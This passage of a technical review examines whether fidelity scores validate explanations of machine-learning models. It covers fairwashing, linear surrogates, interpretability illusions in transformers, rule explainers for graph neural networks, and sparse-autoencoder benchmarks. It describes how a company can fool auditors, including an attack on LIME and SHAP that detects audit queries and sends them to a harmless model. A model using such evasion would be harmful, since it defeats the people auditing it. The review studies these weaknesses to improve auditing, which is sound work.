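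A company that knows about the detector can try to stay below its threshold. For one model with a parity gap of 0.214, Shamsabadi and colleagues found a surrogate that had no gap and passed at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, they could not get the gap below 0.107. A stricter threshold limits the deception, but too strict a threshold will flag honest surrogates. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes from this work that detection cannot eliminate fairwashing in general. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) adds that companies can manipulate the data sample an auditor uses, and describes the contest between companies and auditors as an arms race.

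### Predicting the model and predicting the data

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) examines a different inference, that a surrogate that matches an accurate network must also capture what makes the network accurate. The paper's linearity score, λ, is the fidelity of the best linear surrogate, measured by R-squared. A score near 1 means the network behaves almost like a linear model.

On data about medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92. Eshbaugh then compared three models' predictions with the true costs:

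| Model | R-squared with true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate matched the network closely but predicted the actual costs less accurately than an ordinary linear model. This doesn't make it a bad explanation of the network, because it was fitted to the network's outputs, including its mistakes, rather than to the costs. On the data used to fit them, a surrogate can never have a smaller squared error in predicting costs than an ordinary least-squares model of the same form, because least squares finds the linear model with the smallest such error. As Zhou argued about extracted rules, accuracy is the wrong standard for someone who wants to understand the network.

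The result does show that the surrogate can't explain the network's advantage. The network's R-squared exceeds the ordinary linear model's by 0.09, and the surrogate reproduces none of that gain. The 8% of variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate misses may include the curves and interactions that make the network more accurate. A reader who wants to know what drives insurance costs would also do better with the ordinary linear model than with the surrogate.

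Some of the shortfall may come from the way Eshbaugh fitted the models or split the data. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits, scored on the data used to fit them, the difference of 0.11 would equal the part of the network's error that a linear model could predict. Adding that linear correction to the network would then raise its R-squared from 0.87 to 0.98. It would be surprising if a well-trained network had an error that easy to correct.

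### Familiar and unfamiliar data

To test what happens when the data change, Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict house prices in Californian areas with the middle 80% of incomes, then tested it on areas with the lowest and highest 10%. The errors below are root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Incomes | Fidelity (λ) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
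| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity more than halved in low-income areas. Eshbaugh attributes this to the network's strongly non-linear behaviour there. The drop could also come from how R-squared is calculated, because it divides the surrogate's squared error by the variance of the network's outputs. If predicted prices vary less among low-income areas, the same error gives a lower score.

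In high-income areas, fidelity was almost the same as in the middle band, but the network's error rose by almost 80% and the surrogate became more accurate than the network. The fidelity score didn't show that the network had become unreliable, because fidelity doesn't use the true prices and isn't designed to measure accuracy. A reader who takes a high score as a reason to trust the network's predictions could easily miss this.

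Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a more direct failure, in which explanations that matched a model on familiar data stopped matching it on new data. They studied small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They simplified part of each network, rather than fitting a separate surrogate, and checked whether the network still made the same predictions. Researchers often use such simplified versions to interpret networks.

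The first task was to close brackets in the right order, as in "([])". The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket still open. It does this through attention, a mechanism that determines which earlier symbols to use. Friedman and colleagues compressed the numbers that control attention into a few dimensions that captured most of their variation.

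With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket arrangements from the training data. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original had learned the task.

Another simplification had the opposite effect, making the network look better at deep nesting than it was. It forced the network to attend to a single earlier symbol instead of spreading its attention over several. The simplified version matched the original on new arrangements, but was slightly more accurate than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

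The researchers repeated the compression test on code-completion networks trained on Java functions. The simplified versions matched the networks less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The drop in agreement was largest when the next characters repeated a name used earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. Agreement did not fall noticeably on Java code with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar data don't always expose a difference.

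Friedman and colleagues suggest that compression keeps the features that vary most in familiar data, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and loses finer distinctions that matter only in new cases. Fitting the simplification to more varied data, or training it to be robust, might narrow the gap. Their networks were small and they simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect in large language models is unknown. Even so, a fidelity score from familiar data is weak evidence about new situations, and people often want an explanation because of those situations.

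### Comparing the features behind the predictions

Internal fidelity is a proposed check for surrogates that reach the right outputs from the wrong features. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes it as the similarity in how two models justify their predictions. The usual version, from Messalas and colleagues (2019), has three steps:

1. Apply a feature attribution method, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, to both the model and the surrogate.
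2. List the k most important features for each, on the same input.
3. Average the overlap between the two lists over many inputs.

If the bail model's top three features were race, gender and rent, and a surrogate's were current offence, previous arrests and rent, the overlap would be one feature in three, however high the surrogate's fidelity. In another version, Amparore and colleagues compare the changes to an input that would reverse each model's decision.

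Feature comparisons can expose fairwashing. In a 2019 experiment, Aïvodji and colleagues ranked features with an auditing tool that only needs to query a model. Gender was the second most important feature in the income model but the least important in the rule list that LaundryML produced. Race ranked fifth in the reoffending model and thirteenth in its rule list. A comparison of the top three features would have missed the change in race's rank, so the number of top features compared, k, matters.

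*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compares whole rankings instead, giving more weight to the top places. The score depends on which of the two models is the reference.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how much agreement on answers differs from agreement on reasons in language models. They wanted to know whether researchers can learn about a closed model by studying an open one. Neither model is fitted to imitate the other, so these are not surrogates in the usual sense, but the comparison is similar. They gave 11 models 3,270 yes-or-no questions with accompanying passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no". They then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how much this changed.

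For the typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.718 between preferences but only 0.451 between the effects of removing sentences, so models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences. Some of this gap arises because models tend to agree on the correct answer. For one pair, the squared correlation between preferences was 0.66 over all questions but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that shared a correct answer. When both models answered correctly, agreement on the effects of removing sentences could exceed agreement on preferences.

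Chlenski and colleagues also found that the result depends heavily on what researchers compare. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a typical squared correlation of about 0.9, but they explained less than 1% of the variation in how much each sentence affected the answer. Most pairs of models would have passed a check based on attention, which would not have tested whether they used the same evidence.

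The main weakness of internal fidelity is that it can be no more reliable than the attribution method behind it. When features are correlated, a method may divide the credit between them arbitrarily, so a low overlap doesn't always mean the surrogate is wrong. A high overlap can mislead too, because a company can manipulate the attributions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack on LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods that query a model with altered versions of real inputs. Because many of these altered inputs look unlike any real case, the attacker can add a detector that recognises them and passes them to a harmless model, while a biased model decides real cases. LIME and SHAP then report the features that the harmless model uses.

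Lakkaraju and Bastani's two-feature example shows why this attack is hard to rule out. Shuffling x2 among the inputs while leaving x1 alone changes the model's output about half the time but never changes the explanation's, which reveals that the model uses x2 and the explanation doesn't. But shuffling reveals this only by creating inputs in which x1 and x2 differ, which never occur in the real data. A company could make its model use x2 when the two features are equal and x1 when they differ. The model would then agree with the explanation on every possible input, and no test of its outputs could reveal that it uses the prohibited feature in real cases.

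## What goes wrong when fidelity is scored on something the reader never sees?

In the bail and fairwashing studies, people read the same rules that were scored for fidelity. Some explainers for graph neural networks instead calculate fidelity for rules written in abstract symbols, then show the reader one picture for each symbol. The score stays the same even if a picture is wrong.

### Rules for graph neural networks

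A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as the atoms of a molecule connected by chemical bonds. A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a list of numbers for each node, such as a code for the type of atom. In each layer, the network combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after three layers a node's numbers depend on everything within three steps of it. The network then averages or adds up the numbers across all nodes and classifies the whole graph from the result.

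Much of this research uses Mutagenicity, a data set of 4,337 molecules, each labeled by whether it causes mutations. Chemists associate mutagenic molecules with nitro groups, which have one nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms. A good explanation of an accurate GNN might therefore include the rule "mutagenic if the molecule contains a nitro group". The nitro group is a subgraph, or part of a larger graph.

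Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, introduced GLGExplainer, which produces rules of this kind in five steps:

1. A local explainer picks out the edges that mattered most for each prediction, which leaves one or more small subgraphs per graph.
2. A second GNN converts each subgraph into a list of ten numbers.
3. The method learns a few reference points among these lists and assigns each subgraph to the nearest one. Each reference point is a concept.
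4. A small neural network learns to reproduce the original GNN's predictions from the concepts present in each graph, and the method extracts a logical formula from it.
5. For each concept, the reader sees the one subgraph that lies closest to the reference point.

On Mutagenicity, the method learned one concept for nitro groups and one for everything else. Azzolin and colleagues reported a fidelity of 81%, but this figure measures the small network in step 4 and doesn't depend on the subgraphs in step 5.

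*GraphTrail*, by Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, replaces the local explainer with each node's computation tree, an exact record of the paths along which information reaches that node. Two nodes with the same tree end up with the same numbers, so the GNN can't tell them apart. GraphTrail ranks trees by Shapley value, the average effect on the GNN's performance of adding a tree to different combinations of other trees. It then searches for a short logical formula that matches the GNN's predictions based on which of the top trees are present. For each tree, the reader sees the subgraph that most often produces it in the data.

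### What the score leaves out

Let B be the GNN, f the formula, c(x) the concepts that the method detects in a graph x, and d(x) the displayed subgraphs that x actually contains. Then

fidelity in concept space = share of graphs for which f(c(x)) = B(x)

fidelity of the displayed explanation = share of graphs for which f(d(x)) = B(x).

The headline scores for GLGExplainer and GraphTrail are of the first kind. A reader who has only the formula and the pictures can't detect the concepts the way the method does, and has to rely on d(x). Replacing every picture with a random one would leave the first kind of score unchanged.

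In GLGExplainer, the formula can differ from the small network whose fidelity is scored. When Azzolin and colleagues turned off the step that forces each subgraph into a single concept, the small network still matched the GNN well, but the fidelity of the extracted formulas fell by more than half.

A picture can also be a poor example of its concept. To check for this, Azzolin and colleagues labelled each subgraph with the known motif it matched and measured how uniform the labels were within each concept. The labels were perfectly uniform on Mutagenicity, but all subgraphs that matched no known motif shared the label "Others", so a concept made up of quite different fragments could still get a perfect score.

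Armgaan and colleagues replaced each GLGExplainer concept with its displayed subgraph, checked which graphs contained that subgraph, and measured fidelity again. Fidelity fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on Mutagenicity and from 0.48 to 0 on BAMultiShapes, a synthetic data set in which a graph's class depends on which combination of house, wheel and grid shapes it contains. The starting point on Mutagenicity was already below the original 81%, a gap they attribute partly to leaked test data. Their comparison did not include the same test for GraphTrail's own subgraphs.

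GraphTrail has a similar weakness, because different subgraphs can produce the same computation trees. In a ring of identical atoms, every atom has two neighbours of the same type, each of which also has two, and so on. Rings of three and six atoms therefore produce identical trees. A chemist would care which ring the picture showed, but Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that swapping such subgraphs does not change fidelity. They see a dilemma, since the trees are true to the GNN's calculations but hard for people to read.

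The software also had a bug. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *LogicXGNN* that GraphTrail draws its subgraphs by combining two copies of each tree, one with atom types and one with node numbers, and assumes that both list the nodes in the same order. When the orders differ, atoms end up in the wrong places. This can put a hydrogen atom in a ring, which is chemically impossible because hydrogen normally forms only one bond. A comment in the code already marked the assumption as incorrect. According to Geng and colleagues, the GraphTrail team acknowledged the invalid subgraphs and had redrawn some by hand for their paper. The team also replied that the problem did not affect fidelity, which they calculate from the trees. This is correct, but it also means that the fidelity score could not reveal the bug.

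### How LogicXGNN grounds its rules

Geng and colleagues' alternative, LogicXGNN, builds its rules from patterns that occur in the data. The basic condition in a rule, which they call a predicate, combines the shape of a node's neighbourhood with whether certain of the node's final numbers exceed set thresholds. The neighbourhood extends as many steps as the GNN has layers, and its shape ignores atom types. To choose the numbers and thresholds, the method fits a decision tree that predicts the GNN's output from its final numbers for the whole graph, and keeps the few that are most informative in the tree.

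A graph satisfies a predicate if at least one of its nodes does. LogicXGNN records which training graphs satisfy which predicates, then fits another decision tree that predicts the GNN's output from this record. Each path through the tree becomes a rule.

At this stage a predicate is still a code that no chemist could read. Grounding links it to inputs that a reader can inspect. To do this, LogicXGNN collects the subgraphs that satisfied the predicate and shows the most frequent ones. It also fits a small decision tree that describes the predicate by the atoms in each position. In a toy example from the paper, two predicates have the same shape but different threshold results. The tree distinguishes them by their central node, which is type A in one and type B in the other.

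The descriptions for real molecules are more complicated. Geng and colleagues give an example from BBBP, a data set on whether molecules can cross the blood-brain barrier. A subgraph satisfies this predicate if one position holds exactly one oxygen atom and at least one of four particular bonds joins carbon to oxygen. It also does so if that position holds no oxygen, at least two of the four bonds join carbon to oxygen, and none joins carbon to nitrogen.

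### Data-grounded fidelity

Geng and colleagues propose data-grounded fidelity, which scores an explanation in the form the reader sees. For each test graph, a program checks which displayed subgraphs the graph contains and applies the rule for each class. The explanation gets credit only if exactly one class's rule applies and that class is the GNN's prediction. If no rule applies, or more than one does, the answer counts as wrong. Let w be the weight of the class that the GNN predicts for a graph. Then

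data-grounded fidelity = (sum of w over graphs that earn credit) / (sum of w over all graphs).

The weights are meant to keep a large class from dominating the score. If each class has the same total weight, the score is the balanced fidelity from the loan example, except that the answer must also be unambiguous.

The table gives average percentages over three runs. NCI1 contains molecules tested for anticancer activity, and IMDB contains networks of actors who appeared together.

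| Data set | GLGExplainer: concept space | GLGExplainer: data-grounded | GraphTrail: concept space | GraphTrail: data-grounded | LogicXGNN: data-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 62.16 | 38.98 | 73.90 | 65.93 | 81.36 |
| BBBP | 52.50 | no rules | 97.17 | 50.00 | 85.32 |
| NCI1 | 58.09 | 9.61 | 68.70 | 60.04 | 73.81 |
| IMDB | 53.50 | 0.00 | 66.67 | 35.35 | 74.16 |
| BAMultiShapes | 57.50 | 31.09 | 84.67 | 79.82 | 82.67 |

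Both older methods lost fidelity on every data set where the comparison was possible. The losses ranged from about 5 points for GraphTrail on BAMultiShapes to 53.5 points for GLGExplainer on IMDB. Some of the loss may come from the weighting, since the older methods' own scores are plain percentages.

GLGExplainer's lowest scores also partly reflect how ambiguous answers were scored. In its Mutagenicity rules, a subgraph for one class was part of a subgraph for the other, so a molecule containing the larger subgraph could satisfy both rules. This overlap is a failure of coherence between the explanation's parts. The way such ambiguous answers are scored can bring the total below the 50% that guessing would give on two balanced classes.

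Geng and colleagues reported three other measures. Validity is the share of displayed subgraphs that are real fragments of molecules in the data. Coverage is the share of a class that the rules still classify correctly after all invalid subgraphs are removed. Stability is the number of subgraphs that appear in all three runs, divided by the largest number in any one run.

| Measure (%) | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
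|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity: coverage of mutagenic molecules | 6.1 | 0 | 80.1 |
| Mutagenicity: coverage of other molecules | 75.0 | 78.5 | 82.6 |
| Mutagenicity: validity | 100 | 61.9 | 100 |
| Mutagenicity: stability | 40.0 | 37.5 | 66.7 |
| BBBP: coverage of class 0 | no rules | 0 | 47.9 |
| BBBP: coverage of class 1 | no rules | 0 | 98.2 |
| BBBP: validity | no rules | 0 | 100 |
| BBBP: stability | no rules | 20.0 | 60.0 |

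LogicXGNN achieves perfect validity because it only displays subgraphs taken from the data. Validity is also easy to achieve. A single carbon–carbon bond is a valid fragment of most organic molecules, but it would explain almost nothing about why a GNN classified one of them as mutagenic.

### When an impossible subgraph gets the right answer

An empty explanation can still get a respectable score on data-grounded fidelity. GraphTrail's rules describe only one class and assign everything else to the other. Suppose a rule reads "class 1 if the molecule contains S, otherwise class 0", where S is a chemically impossible structure. No molecule contains S, so the rule always predicts class 0 and gets a balanced score of 50%, like "always deny" in the loan example.

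The BBBP results fit this pattern. None of GraphTrail's subgraphs was valid, and its data-grounded fidelity was 50.00% in all three runs. The better of the two older methods also scored 50.00% with three other types of GNN.

An explanation with a separate rule for each class has no such default. If its rules require some subgraphs to be present and none matches a molecule, no rule applies and the score is 0. GraphTrail's lead over GLGExplainer on Mutagenicity, 65.93% to 38.98%, is therefore misleading. All of GLGExplainer's subgraphs were valid, compared with 61.9% of GraphTrail's, and the two coverage figures average about the same for both, at 41% and 39%.

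Coverage exposes the problem on BBBP, where GraphTrail scores 0 for both classes. It also shows that LogicXGNN's rules cover less than half of class 0, a weakness that isn't visible in its fidelity of 85%. LogicXGNN's coverage averages 73% across the two classes. Invalid subgraphs can't explain the difference between 73% and 85%, because LogicXGNN has none, so data-grounded fidelity must either weight the classes unequally or count matches differently from coverage. The paper doesn't give the weights.

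### How far to trust the comparison

Geng and colleagues' statements about GraphTrail conflict. Their introduction says that on Mutagenicity it has 66% fidelity in concept space, although none of its subgraphs is chemically valid or matches anything in the data. But their table gives a validity of 61.9% on Mutagenicity and 0% only on BBBP. The appendix partly explains the conflict. It says the figures show simplified rules with three concepts per class, while the validity results use each method's default settings, so the claim in the introduction may be true only of the few subgraphs in one figure. However, the introduction applies the claim to GraphTrail's final explanations without that limit, and Geng and colleagues kept the wording in the version published in 2026. The 66% also looks like a mistake, because it matches GraphTrail's data-grounded score rather than its concept-space score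 of 73.9%. The table is the safer source, and it shows that most of GraphTrail's subgraphs for Mutagenicity were valid.

The researchers who designed the new metric also designed LogicXGNN, the method that scores best on it, and some of their choices favoured their method. They reported its best result over several tree depths. They also counted a LogicXGNN predicate as present if a graph either contained a matching subgraph or satisfied the description of atoms and positions, while each concept in the older methods had to match a single displayed subgraph. They could reasonably reply that the descriptions are part of what the reader sees. But they gave no concept-space score for LogicXGNN, so readers can't tell how much fidelity it loses in grounding.

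The evidence that the older methods' fidelity drops is stronger than the evidence for the size of LogicXGNN's lead. Geng and colleagues consulted the developers of both older methods, and their concept-space scores on Mutagenicity are close to those Armgaan and colleagues had reported. Armgaan and colleagues had also found that GLGExplainer's fidelity fell when they scored its displayed subgraphs, though they too had a rival method to promote.

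Even a high data-grounded score doesn't mean a person can follow the rules. In BAMultiShapes, a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three shapes. LogicXGNN's rules for the other class list ten alternative combinations of predicates, with labels such as p280 and p4495. Its BBBP rules assign a molecule that satisfies p38 and p61 to class 0 whether or not it satisfies p54, yet they include p54 in both cases. A program can apply such rules easily, so their length and redundancy don't lower the score.

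### Fidelity after deleting parts of a graph

Another common fidelity test for graphs deletes everything outside the explanation and checks whether the GNN's prediction changes. The evidence about this test comes mostly from local explanations. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (Su, Duta and colleagues, 2024) found that the score is "easily saturated" for networks that work on hypergraphs, in which one edge can join many nodes. A prediction that stays the same counts as a complete success even if the network's confidence falls from 90% to 51%. On Cora, a standard real-world data set, randomly chosen explanations changed only about 1% of predictions, as few as those of some purpose-built explainers. The random explanations kept about 90% of the links, and the network could often classify a node from its own features alone. Random explanations also did well on a finer score based on the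 predicted probabilities. On a synthetic data set where the links did matter, they changed 81% of predictions. Su and colleagues therefore also report the size of each explanation and test on data that require the graph's structure. The problem extends to their global explanations, which represent each concept by the local explanation of one typical node. Explanations with high fidelity can also leave out much of what is relevant to the task. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested local explanations of a GNN that detects security flaws in software. Fidelity ranged from 74% to 92%, but the explanations included only 7% to 64% of the lines of code that triggered the flaws. Some lines may be missing because of the detector rather than the explainer, since the detectors in the study also reacted to text unrelated to the flaws.

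## Does accurate reconstruction show that the features found are real?

Sparse autoencoders have a weakness similar to that of the rules for graph neural networks. Researchers score an autoencoder on how closely it reproduces a network's activations, but readers use the list of features it produces. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that a good score often doesn't show that those features are really in the network.

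### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Researchers call this the superposition hypothesis. Any one activation would then be the sum of a few feature directions out of many thousands, and the autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design:

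1. The activation vector x is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token, which is a word or part of a word. In Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B, x has 2,304 numbers.
2. An encoder turns x into a sparse code z, which has one number for each dictionary entry. Most of these numbers are zero.
3. The dictionary, or decoder, holds a direction d for each entry. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 entries for Gemma, 32 times the number of dimensions.
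4. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its number in the code: x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + a constant.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce a loss:

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the numbers in z).

The first term is the reconstruction loss and the second is the sparsity penalty. A higher λ gives codes with fewer active entries. Newer designs limit active entries in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest entries in each code, BatchTopK applies that limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. Matryoshka autoencoders learn a series of nested dictionaries. After training, researchers label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most.

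The usual score is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²).

This is the R-squared formula for surrogates, applied to vectors. Explained variance is therefore a form of fidelity that compares the explanation with the model's internal activations instead of its outputs. This comparison is stricter, but the score still depends only on the total, x̂, not on which entries add up to it.

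Suppose a network represents "red" as the direction (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a red square gives the activation (1, 1). An autoencoder with those two directions as entries reconstructs the activation exactly, using a code of 1 for each. If it also has an entry for "red square", pointing halfway between the two, it can reconstruct the activation exactly with a code of 1.41 for that entry alone. This reduces the sparsity penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "red square" entry, even though the network represents a red square only as a combination of "red" and "square".

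Without a sparsity limit, an autoencoder with enough dictionary entries could pass each activation through unchanged and score 1. The limit prevents this copying, much as a size limit does for decision trees. But many different dictionaries can meet the limit and score about equally well, as many different trees can.

### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at random strengths. They then trained four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 dictionary entries and about 20 active at a time, the same numbers as in the data. To measure recovery, they compared each true feature with the most similar dictionary entry using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions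 and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In the simpler setting, where all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The researchers attribute this to its strict limit on each code, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

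In the more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Almost all the features they recovered were common ones. In the distribution the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an autoencoder can greatly reduce its loss while missing most of the features.

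This failure is less surprising to mathematicians. As Korznikov and colleagues note, earlier work on learning dictionaries had shown that the problem is computationally hard, and that the data may not determine a unique answer. Real networks may also differ from this test, in which features occurred independently of one another. The researchers therefore repeated it on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial data with correlated features. With 20 active entries, the results were:

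| Design | Explained variance | Average similarity of true features to their best match |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Explained variance ranked the four designs correctly here, but it was misleading as an absolute measure. A design with a seemingly good score of 0.80 had features that mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

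### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model. For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines in which part of the autoencoder stayed random:

- **Frozen decoder:** The dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** The weights that determine which inputs activate each entry stay random. The dictionary and the activation thresholds still learn.
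- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The dictionary directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

If a metric shows that an autoencoder has learned real features, ordinary autoencoders should score much higher on it than these baselines do.

The researchers measured explained variance, interpretability, probing and editing. To measure interpretability, a language model describes an entry from the texts that activate it most, and a second copy of the model uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it. Probing measures how well one entry can identify a concept, such as whether a review is positive. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both interpretability and probing. Editing transfers parts of the code for one word to another. For example, an edit from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place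 Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

The paper's headline results put the baselines close to ordinary autoencoders: 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these figures come from different baselines. The full results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma show that no single baseline did well on everything:

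| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Meta's Llama-3-8B, ordinary autoencoders scored significantly higher on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. The remaining results don't show that the versions are equal, because each had only three training runs. The gap between 0.79 and 0.85 in explained variance is larger than it looks, because the soft-frozen version leaves about 45% more variance unexplained than the ordinary one.

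We can learn little about any version from the editing scores on the other two layers. On layer 19 of Gemma, all versions, including the ordinary one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. By the score's definition, an edit that changed nothing would get about 0.5, because it would fail completely at the first task and succeed completely at the second.

The soft-frozen decoder, which produced the closest matches on reconstruction and editing, is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any random starting direction, but an entry can still move a long way towards the feature. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304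 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The entry's encoder can also learn exactly when to activate.

A tighter limit answers part of this objection. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.691, but editing fell only to 0.681 and probing to 0.637. Entries that could barely move still produced most of the editing score. The frozen decoder wasn't wholly random either, because for the main results the researchers drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. It therefore already reflected which directions vary most.

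### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Another way to test the metrics is to randomise the network and train an ordinary autoencoder on it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A random network has learned nothing, so any features in it must come from the text or the network's architecture.

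They used three kinds of random network. The first had its original weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input. As a control, they also ran the trained network with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that no token had a consistent representation.

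For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 entries and then used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated each entry. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random networks' reconstruction scores were also much closer to each other than to the control's. The results held when the researchers trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text.

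In one random network, an entry responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In another, an entry responded to "trainers" whether the word meant sports shoes, tennis coaches or training equipment. These entries are easy to describe because each responds to a single token. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an autoencoder can find the token again at later layers. Such an entry has some meaning, because it corresponds to something in the text and in the activations, but it isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

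Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate the networks. For each entry, they calculated the share of its total activation that fell on each token, then the entropy of those shares:

entropy = −(sum of share × log of share).

With base-2 logarithms, an entry that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained networks, where the researchers expected more abstract features, but tended to stay low in the random networks. The control had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. Only the trained network had a group of entries that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions.

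Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues report that interpretability scores separated the two in Bricken and colleagues' work on one-layer models, and that autoencoders in Karvonen and colleagues' work extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In Heap and colleagues' own tests, the gap narrowed as models grew. Whether the metrics fail therefore depends on the kind of network and data.

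### Which metrics separate trained from random

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six metrics from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Part of the audit compared a public autoencoder for Gemma with two damaged versions. In one, Chanin shuffled the dictionary so that each entry activated on the same inputs as before but had another entry's direction. In the other, the encoder and dictionary were both random, but the average number of active entries was the same as in the original.

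| Metric | Original | Shuffled dictionary | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, standard version | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, expanded version (sae-probes) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The last two metrics test whether removing a few entries can erase one concept from a classifier without harming others.

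The fully random version scored lower on all six. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines still trained some parts, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. But without a random baseline, a reader might take a probing score of 0.744 as a sign that the autoencoder had learned something.

Shuffling the dictionary made no difference to probing or interpretability scores, because these metrics depend only on when an entry activates. The frozen and soft-frozen decoders both have encoders that can still learn when to activate entries, so their good scores on these metrics don't show that a random autoencoder can pass the tests. The frozen encoder is a better control for these metrics, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its entries had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the ordinary autoencoder averaged 0.90.

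Random variation between runs is another problem. Chanin calculated that two single-run scores on standard probing with one entry must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The headline difference in probing between the ordinary autoencoder and the frozen decoder was 0.03, which was not significant in Korznikov and colleagues' own statistical test, based on three runs each. The threshold was only 0.004 for the expanded version, which uses 113 data sets instead of 5 and which Chanin rates the most reliable of the six metrics.

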